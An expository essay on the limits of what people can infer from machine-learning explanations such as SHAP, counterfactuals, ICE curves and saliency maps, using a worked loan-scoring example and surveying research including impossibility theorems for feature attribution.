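# What People Can and Cannot Infer from Explanations of Machine-Learning Models

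## What an explanation of a model is and what it leaves out

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account, for a human reader, of how the model turns inputs into outputs. The model is a computer program whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, come from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To predict repayment, for example, a bank feeds the records of past borrowers to a training procedure, which searches for parameters that fit those records. The resulting model may have three parameters or many billions. Its outputs affect people who cannot follow the arithmetic, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many methods for describing models to them.

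Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call the recipient of an explanation the explainee. They define explainability as the reasoning that explainees apply to information about a model, in some context and with their own background knowledge. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also include the audience in their definition, since details that make a model clear to an engineer may not help a patient understand it. On either definition, an explainee's conclusions depend partly on the explanation and partly on her background knowledge, so they can easily be wrong.

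### From the world to the explainee

A person who receives an explanation of a model usually wants to know about something in the world, such as whether she is a good credit risk. Information about it reaches her through training data, a model and an explanation, and some can be lost at each step.

The training data are the examples from which the training procedure set the parameters. They cover only the people somebody had records of, and only what somebody measured about them. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, treat data as a way to quantify the observed effects of a phenomenon, which are only part of the phenomenon. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Those records cover loans that the site issued, so they cannot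 show whether people without such a loan would have repaid one. Developers may also leave out some of a dataset's features (the separate quantities that describe each case). Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, started from a dataset on home-equity credit with 23 features and trained their model on six.

A model keeps the patterns in its data that its architecture can represent. Architecture means the model's form, such as a decision tree (a branching sequence of tests), a weighted sum, or a neural network (which passes numbers through layers of simple connected units). A plain weighted sum of income and savings cannot express the pattern that savings matter only for people on low incomes, however clear that pattern is in the data. A neural network can, but it can also pick up patterns that appear in the sample only by chance, and where there are few cases, its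 output depends more on its architecture than on the data. It will also sometimes be wrong. The network that Xuan and colleagues trained reached 73% accuracy.

The explanation in turn covers part of the model. For models too complex to read, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an explanation as any interpretable approximation of the original model. An approximation may be inaccurate even for the case it describes, or it may hold for that case and hardly any other. Sokol and Flach use soundness and completeness to measure these shortcomings, while much of the literature uses the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. The explainee fills any remaining gaps with her own beliefs about banks, illnesses or computers.

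Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes behavior over all inputs, a cohort explanation covers a subgroup of inputs, and a local explanation concerns a single output. They also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read directly. Anyone who has the weights of a short sum can compute its output by hand, and Lundberg and Lee remark that such a model is its own best explanation. For other models, developers apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that relying on post-hoc explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practices and that developers should build interpretable models instead.

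Knowing how a training procedure works is different from understanding the model it produces. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Molnar's online textbook, illustrates this with image classifiers. A person may know that such networks learn to detect edges in their lowest layers without understanding the particular network in use or how it classified one photograph.

### A loan application, explained three ways

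Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, discuss a loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Suppose that her bank uses about the simplest model possible, with both amounts in thousands of dollars:

Score = 10 + 0.5 × income + 2 × balance

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. She scores 10 + 25 + 8 = 43, so the bank turns her down. The average applicant, with an income of 60 and a balance of 5, scores exactly 50.

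A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. To find income's share, the method adds the applicant's features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes when income is added, and averages that change over every possible order. The rule comes from game theory, where Shapley devised it for splitting a joint gain among players. In a weighted sum whose features vary independently, the order makes no difference, and each share is the feature's weight times its difference from its average. Income gets 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −5, and balance gets 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. Income therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 points between her and the average applicant, and balance accounts for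 the other 2.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions by stating that the score would have been different if certain variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. The applicant needs 7 more points, which she could get from $3,500 more in her account or $14,000 more in income. The smallest single change in dollars is to the balance, so the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $7,500 in her account.

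So the counterfactual changes her balance, although income counted more against her. Both explanations are correct. The attribution divides up the gap between her and the average applicant, while the counterfactual finds the smallest change that would get her over the threshold, and an extra thousand dollars in her account adds four times as many points as an extra thousand dollars of income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, excludes counterfactuals for the related reason that they address questions complementary to attribution but distinct from it.

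An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, plots how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The applicant's curve for balance is a straight line that passes through 43 at a balance of 4, climbs 2 points per thousand dollars and reaches 50 at 7.5. Her curve for income climbs half a point per thousand and reaches 50 at an income of 64. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots because an average over cases can hide how individual predictions change. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 cases, a feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it just as steeply for the others. In the averaged curve, the feature appeared to have no meaningful effect.

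| Explanation | Which feature counted most against her? | What happens as one feature rises? | What change would win approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Income (−5, against −2 for balance) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Counterfactual | Not shown | Not shown beyond the one change | 3.5 thousand more in the account |
| ICE curves | Not shown | Half a point per thousand of income, 2 points per thousand of balance | A balance of 7.5 or an income of 64 |

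The table follows Xuan and colleagues' analysis of credit explanations. They define explanatory scope as the set of conclusions that an explanation supports on its own, and a conclusion outside it is an out-of-scope inference. They call an explanation leaky if people can read it correctly only if they know details that it hides.

Images need a different treatment because a single pixel means little on its own. A saliency map marks the parts of an image said to have influenced a prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one by taking the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. A tiny change moves the score most at the pixels with the largest derivatives. The derivative comes from a linear approximation around one image, so the map doesn't describe the effects of large changes to that image.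 Simonyan and colleagues point out that it may also mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

### What the explainee needs to know

None of the loan explanations shows who was in the training data, whether applicants like her repay their loans, or whether the score would work the same way for other people. To read the explanations correctly, she needs to know what data the model learned from, what kind of function the model is, what the explanation method varied or compared against, and what the explanation omits.

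These explanations don't show what data the model was trained on. The weights 0.5 and 2 could have come from three hundred loans to salaried people in one city or from three million loans across a country, and the dollar counterfactual and the ICE curves would be identical. If almost nobody in the records had an income near 50 and a balance near 7.5, the model would still approve such an applicant, as the counterfactual says, but there would be little reason to think the model was right about such people. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets use this as an example of an explanation that fails to convey its own quality, since a counterfactual in a region where the training data are sparse should not be trusted without further investigation.

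Knowing the kind of function changes what she can get out of the same numbers. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum, and that her balance is 1 thousand below average, then an attribution of −2 implies 2 points per thousand dollars for every applicant. She can work out for herself that 3.5 thousand more would be enough. Without that knowledge the inference collapses. Suppose the bank's formula had one more term:

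Score = 10 + 0.5 × income + 2 × balance + 0.1 × (income − 50) × (balance − 4)

For this applicant the new term is zero, and it stays zero as long as only one of the two features changes, so her score, her counterfactual and both ICE curves are unchanged. Her attributions shift slightly because the order of the features now matters. Income lowers her score by 6 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, which averages to −5.5, and balance gets −2.5. None of these changes would alarm her. But a man with an income of 30 and a balance of 14 scores 53 under the original formula and gets a loan. Under the new one he scores 33, and at his income he would score 33 with any balance, so no amount of saving would help him. An applicant sees only her own ICE curves, but comparing the curves of many applicants would expose the difference. Goldstein and colleagues show that a feature's curves all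 have the same shape when it does not interact with the others.

Günther and colleagues point out that to act on a counterfactual, their applicant would have to assume that saving more than the suggested amount won't hurt and that the advice will still hold if her other features change while she saves. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. The first assumption fails in their example of a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, where going further in the recommended direction cancels the approval. Even under the formula above, the smallest sufficient change puts her exactly on the threshold, so if her income falls by $1,000 while she saves, her score ends at 49.5 and the bank refuses her again.

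An explanation also depends on choices made within the method. SHAP compared her with the average applicant. If the bank had instead compared her with approved applicants, and their income averaged 52 and their balance 8, the attributions would have been −1 for income and −8 for balance, reversing the ranking. A counterfactual likewise depends on how "nearest" is defined. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. If incomes typically lie 20 thousand from the median and balances 2 thousand, a raise of 14 thousand is the smaller step (0.7 of the spread, against 1.75 for the balance), so the counterfactual changes income. They illustrate the effect of this choice with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual that raised a prior grade average from 2.7 to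 8.4, far outside the range of real grades. When the distance measure accounted for the spread, the counterfactual left the grade average unchanged and raised the entrance-exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

SHAP has an interventional version, which ignores dependencies between features, and a conditional version, which respects them. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each as ongoing. The choice can determine whether a feature gets any credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it correlates with features that were inputs.

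Omissions are the hardest thing for an explainee to notice because nothing in the explanation marks them. It helps to separate explicated information, which an explanation states, from unspecified information, which readers may wrongly think it states. The bank's counterfactual does not mention income, which was the larger part of her shortfall. The stakes are higher in the law-school example, where the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race and those for white students did not, though the same network scored them all. A white student who read only his own explanation might have concluded that race played no part, and Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference.

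### Two errors

A person given an explanation can mistake it for a description of the whole model. The applicant would do this if she concluded from the counterfactual that the bank considers only savings, or from the attribution that income is the main reason most applicants are rejected. The same formula would give another applicant, with an income of 60 and a balance of 1, attributions of 0 for income and −8 for balance. Xuan and colleagues saw interviewees generalize from one applicant to others in this way.

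She can also mistake a change in her score for a change in her likelihood of repaying. Suppose she borrows $3,500 from her brother and deposits it the day before she reapplies. Her score rises to 50 and she gets the loan, as in the counterfactual, but she is no more likely to repay than before, and she now has another debt. Sokol and Flach stress in their fact sheets that most explanations are not causal. An action that changes the model's output does not necessarily change what the output is supposed to measure. When Chen and colleagues tested which version of SHAP served loan applicants better, they set the top-ranked features to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. That is the right test for a person who wants approval, but it doesn't show whether anyone's actual risk would have fallen.

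The distinction between explaining a model and explaining reality goes back to how Wachter and colleagues defined counterfactual explanations. They modeled them on statements about what a person would believe if some fact were different, and observed that such statements describe the person's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. It may be true that she would not trust him if he had been born in another month, but we learn nothing about Capricorns from this. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes the same distinction for attributions, treating how far a model matches reality as "another question altogether" from recreating its decision boundary.

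More access to the model helps with the first error but does little about the second. Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read directly helps most with the first, because it leaves no partial account to mistake for the whole. But the applicant in this example could have the bank's entire formula, including its weights and threshold, and still not know whether people with $7,500 in their accounts repay their loans. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim more for interpretability, listing among its benefits a guarantee that "an underlying truthful causality exists in the model reasoning". Reading a formula can show a person which variables it uses and how, but finding out whether those variables cause repayment requires evidence about borrowers.

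## Arguments about what an explanation entitles its reader to conclude

The applicant could avoid both errors more easily if her bank told her which conclusions its explanation supports, but the bank may not know. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers who propose explanation methods rarely state what people can conclude from them, or under which assumptions.

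SHAP's rule for dividing up a prediction is exact, and −5 was the right number for income under that rule. But the rule only defines what SHAP computes, and leaves open which question about the bank or the applicant the number can be used to answer. Haufe and colleagues call this circular, because the method defines the problem it solves. Their example is LIME, a popular attribution method that makes many small changes to one input, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. LIME's inventors never defined which features a correct explanation would highlight, so nobody can check its output against a standard. Researchers have proposed axioms for such methods, such as the requirement that a feature with no effect on the output get a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues accept these as sanity checks, but a method can satisfy them all without being fit for any particular use.

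People want to use explanations to check models and data, discover new scientific associations, and find out what to change to get a better outcome. A radiologist, for example, would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if the explanation highlighted tissue she considered cancerous, and less if it highlighted something she knew was unrelated to cancer. Her reasoning assumes that a highlighted feature is informative about cancer. Haufe and colleagues reject this assumption because popular methods also highlight features with no statistical relation to the outcome. They make the same criticism of models that people can read directly, whose advocates rarely state what interpretations the models allow.

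Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that many methods lack a purpose. They caricature a typical paper as one in which the researchers present some theorems, show a heat map that looks the way everyone expects, and beat rival methods on a benchmark they designed themselves. They argue that a method should serve at least one purpose and that its inventors should show how it does so. Purposes can also conflict. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals for understanding decisions, contesting them and getting better ones. A counterfactual meant to help an applicant get a loan should leave out age, because she can't change it. But if she suspects age discrimination, she needs to know whether she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger. Unless the bank tells her which purpose its counterfactual serves, she can't tell whether age is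 missing because it made no difference or because she can't change it.

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) finds little agreement on what an explanation is, and notes that researchers and users move between technical and everyday senses of the word. An engineer may count a weighted sum fitted to a model's outputs as an explanation, while a patient who asks for one wants help deciding on her treatment.

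In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to work on foundations before inventing more methods. To measure the problem, they collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined an objective for explanations, and 11% included a user study. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time. With 12% of those answers in dispute, the 11% figures are only rough estimates, but the gap between 11% and 77% is too large for such errors to explain.

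Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, although the methods they used mostly describe models, and the same number wanted to increase trust. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 said explanations had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

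Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also had working methods long before it had a theory. They argue that deep-learning researchers could see their predictions improve on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability researchers have no comparable way to tell whether they are making progress. This seems right to me only when nobody has specified what an explanation will be used for. A developer who uses an explanation to find a bug can see whether she found it.

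### What readers supply themselves

People who aren't told what an explanation means have to work it out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that they do this with the ideas they use to understand one another. They treat the system as an actor that has a picture of the world and acts on that picture. They then attribute its behavior to three things: the actor's beliefs and desires (intentionality), the things in the world that shaped them (intent causes), and the things that affected the outcome without passing through the actor's mind (external causes).

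A self-driving car that crashes into a wall illustrates the difference between an intent cause and an external cause. Debris on the car's camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it drove at 50, hit a bump it could not have observed and veered off the road. A person who hears this will understand that the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at 50. The debris is an intent cause because it led to the false belief, and the bump is an external cause.

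Suppose that she gets only a saliency map with the sign marked. She learns that the sign influenced the output, and she will probably supply the belief and the desire herself. But the map could look the same whether the network had picked up the digits on the sign or the color of its rim. Similarly, the applicant who sees an attribution of −5 for income may conclude that the bank's program distrusts people on low incomes, and then expect it to make an exception for a temporary pay cut, as a loan officer might. But the formula has no input for whether a pay cut is temporary.

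Jacovi and colleagues draw mostly on research into how people explain human behavior, but they also cite a study in which computer-science students, like non-experts, attributed humanlike intentions to AI systems. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in natural language. They recommend that explanations explicitly state the missing information that readers might otherwise guess wrongly, along with the contrast case, the alternative outcome that the explanation compares with the actual one.

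They also propose that an explanation succeeds if it leaves the explainee with an understanding that further examples of the system's behavior do not contradict. They don't require faithfulness, because they doubt that a readable explanation can be completely faithful and because people accept each other's explanations without that guarantee. If an example contradicts her understanding, the explainee can revise it and try again. This standard is reasonable for a developer, who can run thousands of cases. But an applicant who sees only one decision will never encounter a contradiction, so she could be badly wrong about the bank and have no way of finding out.

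Freiesleben and König would oppose dropping faithfulness. They distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons for it, and worry that researchers are fitting explanations to human intuition until they offer only good reasons. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which applies a design method to the detection of fake reviews, warns that faithful explanations may be useless to people and that stories people find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

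### Whose failure is it?

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) divides failures of explanations into system-specific and user-specific ones. User-specific failures come from the inferences a particular person makes. A system-specific failure is either a misleading explanation, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, or a contradictory one, where faithful pieces of information conflict. The conflict can be within one explanation, between one method's explanations of similar cases, or between different methods' explanations of the same case.

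The division helps with diagnosis, but one symptom can have several causes. Suppose two similar applicants get very different explanations. The method may have drawn different random samples. The model may treat the two applicants differently, in which case the explanations should differ. Or the applicants may only seem similar to the person comparing them. Bove and colleagues suggest checking faithfulness first, since developers can do that without users.

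I have two doubts about where they draw the line. First, they count an explanation of a wrong prediction as misleading even if it describes the model perfectly. Gilpin and colleagues discuss a cancer classifier whose saliency map highlights the hospital's name on the image, and they call the explanation accurate and the model faulty. A developer would welcome that explanation but a patient might be misled by it, so whether it has failed depends on who is reading it and why. Second, we can blame a user for a bad inference only if there was a standard she should have followed, and Haufe and colleagues complain that developers rarely provide one.

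### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Much of the disagreement over what people may infer is about whether explanations concern the model or the world. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, hold that by default they concern the model. Haufe is one of the paper's many authors, so it is not independent support for his own complaint. It separates this question from whether a relationship is causal or a mere correlation, which gives four cases:

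| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | Type 1: correctly identifying what causes what inside the model | Type 3: correctly identifying a cause inside the model, but wrongly implying that it is a cause in the world |
| Correlations | Type 2: wrongly presenting a correlation inside the model as a cause | Type 4: presenting a correlation in the model as an explanation of something in the world |

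In the loan example, the claim that a balance of $7,500 would have raised the applicant's score to 50 is type 1 in this table. If she infers that depositing her brother's money makes her more likely to repay, she makes the type 3 mistake. In the mortality example, body mass index received credit although it was not an input to the model. Someone who concluded that changing the recorded index would change the model's output would make the type 2 mistake, and someone who concluded from the same number that losing weight prolongs life would make the type 4 mistake. Losing weight may well prolong some people's lives, but this explanation is not evidence that it does.

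Only one of the four cells describes a correct use, which makes explanations look worse than they are. Weaker claims fall between "this is how the model works" and "this is what causes repayment", such as that a pattern might be worth testing. Afroogh and colleagues allow for these in their text, saying that attributions can at best serve as hints for generating hypotheses.

It is easy to confuse whether an explanation is accurate about a model with whether experts agree with it. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of a language model that assigned imaging protocols to neuroradiology patients. Removing the words highlighted by its heat maps substantially reduced the model's performance, but experts found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive concepts. The paper concludes that the maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. That doesn't follow from the experts' review,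 because they were judging which words should matter to a clinician. Since removing the highlighted words reduced performance, the maps may have correctly identified the words the model relied on, and the model may have been relying on the wrong ones.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that vendors sell explanations to doctors and banks as a reason to trust decisions about patients and borrowers, and that talk of "reasons" and "decision factors" invites causal readings. This is their reply to anyone who says that nobody promised to explain the world. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs, as clinical testing showed that acetaminophen works before anyone fully understood how.

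### What an explanation can add to a prediction

Even someone who keeps the model and the world apart might hope that an explanation will help her notice when the model is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that it can't do so on its own. (They are a different group from the one that compared versions of SHAP.) They distinguish three things that a person might understand, each of which is a function of an input X:

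- The task decision boundary, f(X), gives the true answer. In the loan example it separates people who would repay from people who would not.
- The model decision boundary, g(X), gives the model's answer. It separates people who score at least 50 from people who score less.
- The model error, z(X), is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 earlier user studies and could relate every quantitative measure of understanding in them to one of these.

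1. Existing methods compute an explanation from g. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods all consult the model, and none of them looks up whether this borrower repaid. Given the model and the input, the explanation therefore contains no further information about the true answer.

2. Suppose that a person sees an input but not the model's output. Without an explanation, nothing connects her guess about the output to the model itself. An explanation provides a connection, so it can improve her understanding of the model's decision boundary. This is their first theorem.

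3. Suppose instead that she sees the output. She now knows what the model decided in this case, and all that remains is whether it was right. When there are only two possible answers, knowing that the model is wrong is the same as knowing the true answer.

4. In some tasks she knows the true answer already. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks, because the model is imitating human judgment, for example by recognizing objects in photographs. She can compare the model's answer with her own and see any error without an explanation.

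5. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, she doesn't know the true answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's output is the best prediction that anyone could extract from the model. If an explanation contained usable evidence that the output was wrong, the model could have given a better output. So a person with no knowledge of the task can do no better than follow the model every time.

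The second theorem is therefore that, without knowledge of the task, a person who has seen the prediction cannot improve her understanding of the true boundary or the model's errors from an explanation derived only from the model. It also follows that in discovery tasks, a person without such knowledge working with a model cannot outperform the better of the two working alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the association is a good one.

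The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which I think proves slightly less than the theorem claims. A model can give its best answer every time and still be more reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose the alien knows that classifiers tend to make more mistakes near their thresholds, which is knowledge about machine learning and not about lending. If an explanation shows that one borrower scored 50.5 and another scored 90, the alien can infer that the first approval is more likely to be a mistake, so it has learned something about model error. It still has no reason to overturn either decision, so the conclusion about joint performance holds.

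Knowledge of the task changes the result because a person can check the explanation against it. She may know that a feature is irrelevant, or that it should push the prediction the other way. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated, someone who knows that education is associated with less reoffending has grounds to doubt the prediction. Without the explanation, she would not have known to apply that knowledge. Developers who debug models benefit in the same way, since they usually know the right answers.

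The reader's knowledge has to be correct, though. Chen and colleagues give the word "Chicago" as an example of something people recognize as irrelevant to whether a hotel review is fake, but they later explain why it is relevant in one dataset. Crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention a particular street or neighborhood. A reader who distrusted the model for relying on "Chicago" would have been wrong, though she might have learned something about fake reviews. Haufe and colleagues argue that a model may need a feature unrelated to the outcome to correct for noise in another feature. Even a reader who is right that a feature is unrelated can therefore be wrong to reject the prediction.

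*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two controlled studies and finds that in one, all three types of explanation improved people's decisions about deceptive hotel reviews. In the other, on the sentiment of texts, explanations added little to what people could already do. The improvement is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem, because the participants could read the reviews and had some idea of how people write. But it shows that the theorem is no reason to expect explanations to fail in practice. How much explanations help depends on what people know and on whether the explanation adds information they can combine with that knowledge.

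Chen and colleagues also suggest including information about the true answers in the explanation. Even the alien could use an explanation that included, for instance, the fact that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

### Explanations as idealized models

Explanations often describe the model incorrectly, although I have mostly assumed so far that they are correct. LIME's weighted sum computes a different function from the neural network it describes, and the two sometimes disagree. Critics conclude that such explanations are rationalizations that provide only the feeling of understanding.

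Philosophers of science have a good reply to this. Scientists use models that they know to be false in places. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. The van der Waals equation includes their interactions and is more accurate over a wider range, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Biologists simplify even more when they explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this lets them isolate the long-run benefit of returning favors.

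Falsehoods of this sort make a model simple enough to grasp, signal that a factor makes no important difference, or remove real influences so that one pattern stands out. LIME's falsehoods arguably do the same. It replaces a network with a short sum, grays out the parts of an image that hardly matter, and ignores large changes so that the reader can see the effects of small ones. If false models can yield understanding in physics and biology, being false in places doesn't prevent an explanation from doing so too.

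I find this convincing as an answer to the claim that unfaithful explanations can never help. Whether a particular explanation helps depends on what its reader knows about it. A physicist knows that gas molecules interact even though the ideal gas law leaves this out, and she knows roughly when the law stops working. A layperson who sees a grayed-out background may well conclude that the network ignored it completely.

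The bank's formula with the extra term, 0.1 × (income − 50) × (balance − 4), shows why this second kind of knowledge matters. A weighted sum fitted to cases close to the applicant's would have weights of about 0.5 and 2 and omit the extra term. For anyone whose income is within $5,000 of hers and whose balance is within $2,000, the omission changes the score by at most 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1 point, so the sum is an excellent idealization within that range. For the man with an income of 30 and a balance of 14, it gives 53 when his real score is 33. The applicant can't tell from the weights alone where the sum stops being accurate. The bank could add one sentence giving the range and the largest error within it, so that she knows when to rely on the sum.

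Freiesleben and König take a similar view of partial explanations. They argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME aren't wrong, because they correctly describe some formal aspect of the model and no simple description could cover every aspect. They see the fact that people can easily manipulate these explanations as evidence that the explanations are hard to interpret, and they want several methods that reveal different aspects. They also say that many methods probe models with inputs unlike anything in the training data, where even models with similar accuracy disagree. So the applicant needs to know the range of inputs in which the explanation matches the model, and the range in which the model has had enough data to be reliable.

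Scientists also have reasons to trust an idealization, chiefly that its predictions have held up. Someone with access to the bank's model could test an explanation in the same way, by changing inputs and comparing the results, but the applicant can't. If LIME and SHAP rank her features differently, she may not know whether one of them has failed or whether they measure different things.

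## Mathematical results on what follows from an explanation

Some questions about what a person can conclude from an explanation have provable answers. A conclusion follows from an explanation only if it holds for every model that could have produced that explanation. If two models produce the same explanation but differ on some point, a person can't settle that point from the explanation alone.

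Take a model that multiplies two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Suppose the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. The average output is then zero, and it stays zero if one feature is fixed and the other varies. So when SHAP adds the features one at a time, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes the whole product. SHAP averages these contributions over the two orders, which gives each feature half the product.

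At the inputs (1, −2) and (−1, 2), the output is −2 and each feature gets an attribution of −1. But raising x₁ by 1 lowers the output to −4 in the first case and raises it to 0 in the second. A feature with an attribution of zero can also affect the output. At (0, 3), both features get zero, yet raising x₁ by 1 raises the output from 0 to 3.

The explainee may reply that she knows her own features, so she can tell the two inputs apart. That helps only if she also knows that the model is a product. Suppose that the features are spread symmetrically around zero, and consider a second model:

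g(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ − 2x₁ + x₂/2

The second model is a sum of one-feature functions, so SHAP gives each feature the value of its own part. At (1, −2) both parts equal −1 and the output is −2, so the input, output and attributions match the first model's. Yet changing x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the first model's output to −4 and raises the second's to 3.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method with two popular properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties,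 and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's rate of change along the path from a comparison input to the actual one.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose the explainee sees attributions of −1 and −1 at the input (1, −2), which both f and g produce, and must decide whether the output rises or falls with x₁. She may decide partly by chance, so let p be the probability that she answers "rises". She is right with probability p if the model is g and 1 − p if it is f. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attributions and flipped a coin. They show that a rich enough class of models contains infinitely many such pairs, which share their attributions but behave arbitrarily differently near the input, and infinitely many pairs with different attributions that behave identically there.

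The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary on both sides of its current value and that part of the baseline lies further away than the changes the explainee has in mind. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside that range is enough. The second is that the class of possible models can combine any behavior near the input with many different behaviors further away. Neural networks of ordinary size can do this, but weighted sums can't, which is why the loan applicant could interpret her attributions correctly once she knew the score was a weighted sum.

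The theorem is about the worst case. A test counts as no better than guessing if it fails for one pair of models, however strange, so the theorem doesn't establish how often a reader would be wrong about the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods can fail on average, over a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that took SHAP values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, which doesn't follow, as the product at (0, 3) shows.

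The model's rate of change at an input correctly predicts how the output responds to very small changes. SHAP can get even those wrong, because it also depends on what the model does far from that input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to measure it. An ICE curve does this for one feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains another impossibility result, for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that failure on simple functions is more surprising than failure on complex ones. It proposes attributions for groups of features. In the product example, attributing −2 to the pair would avoid suggesting that either feature has an effect of its own, but the explainee still wouldn't know which way to move x₁.

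### Informative explanations

The explainee might still learn something about the model from an explanation that can't answer one particular question. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines what this means, starting with the set F of all models that she considers possible. After she sees the output for her own case, only the models that give this output remain, and these form the set F_predict. After she sees the explanation, only the models in F_predict that would also have produced this explanation remain, and these form F_explain.

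An explanation that rules out at least one model is non-trivial, but this is a low bar, since it may rule out only a few oddities. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether the remaining set is less complex, and they measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs z₁, …, zₙ at random and flip a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The Rademacher complexity is the quality of this match, averaged over the draws and the coin flips:

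Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) over all f in F ]

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its fixed outputs match coin flips only by chance. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

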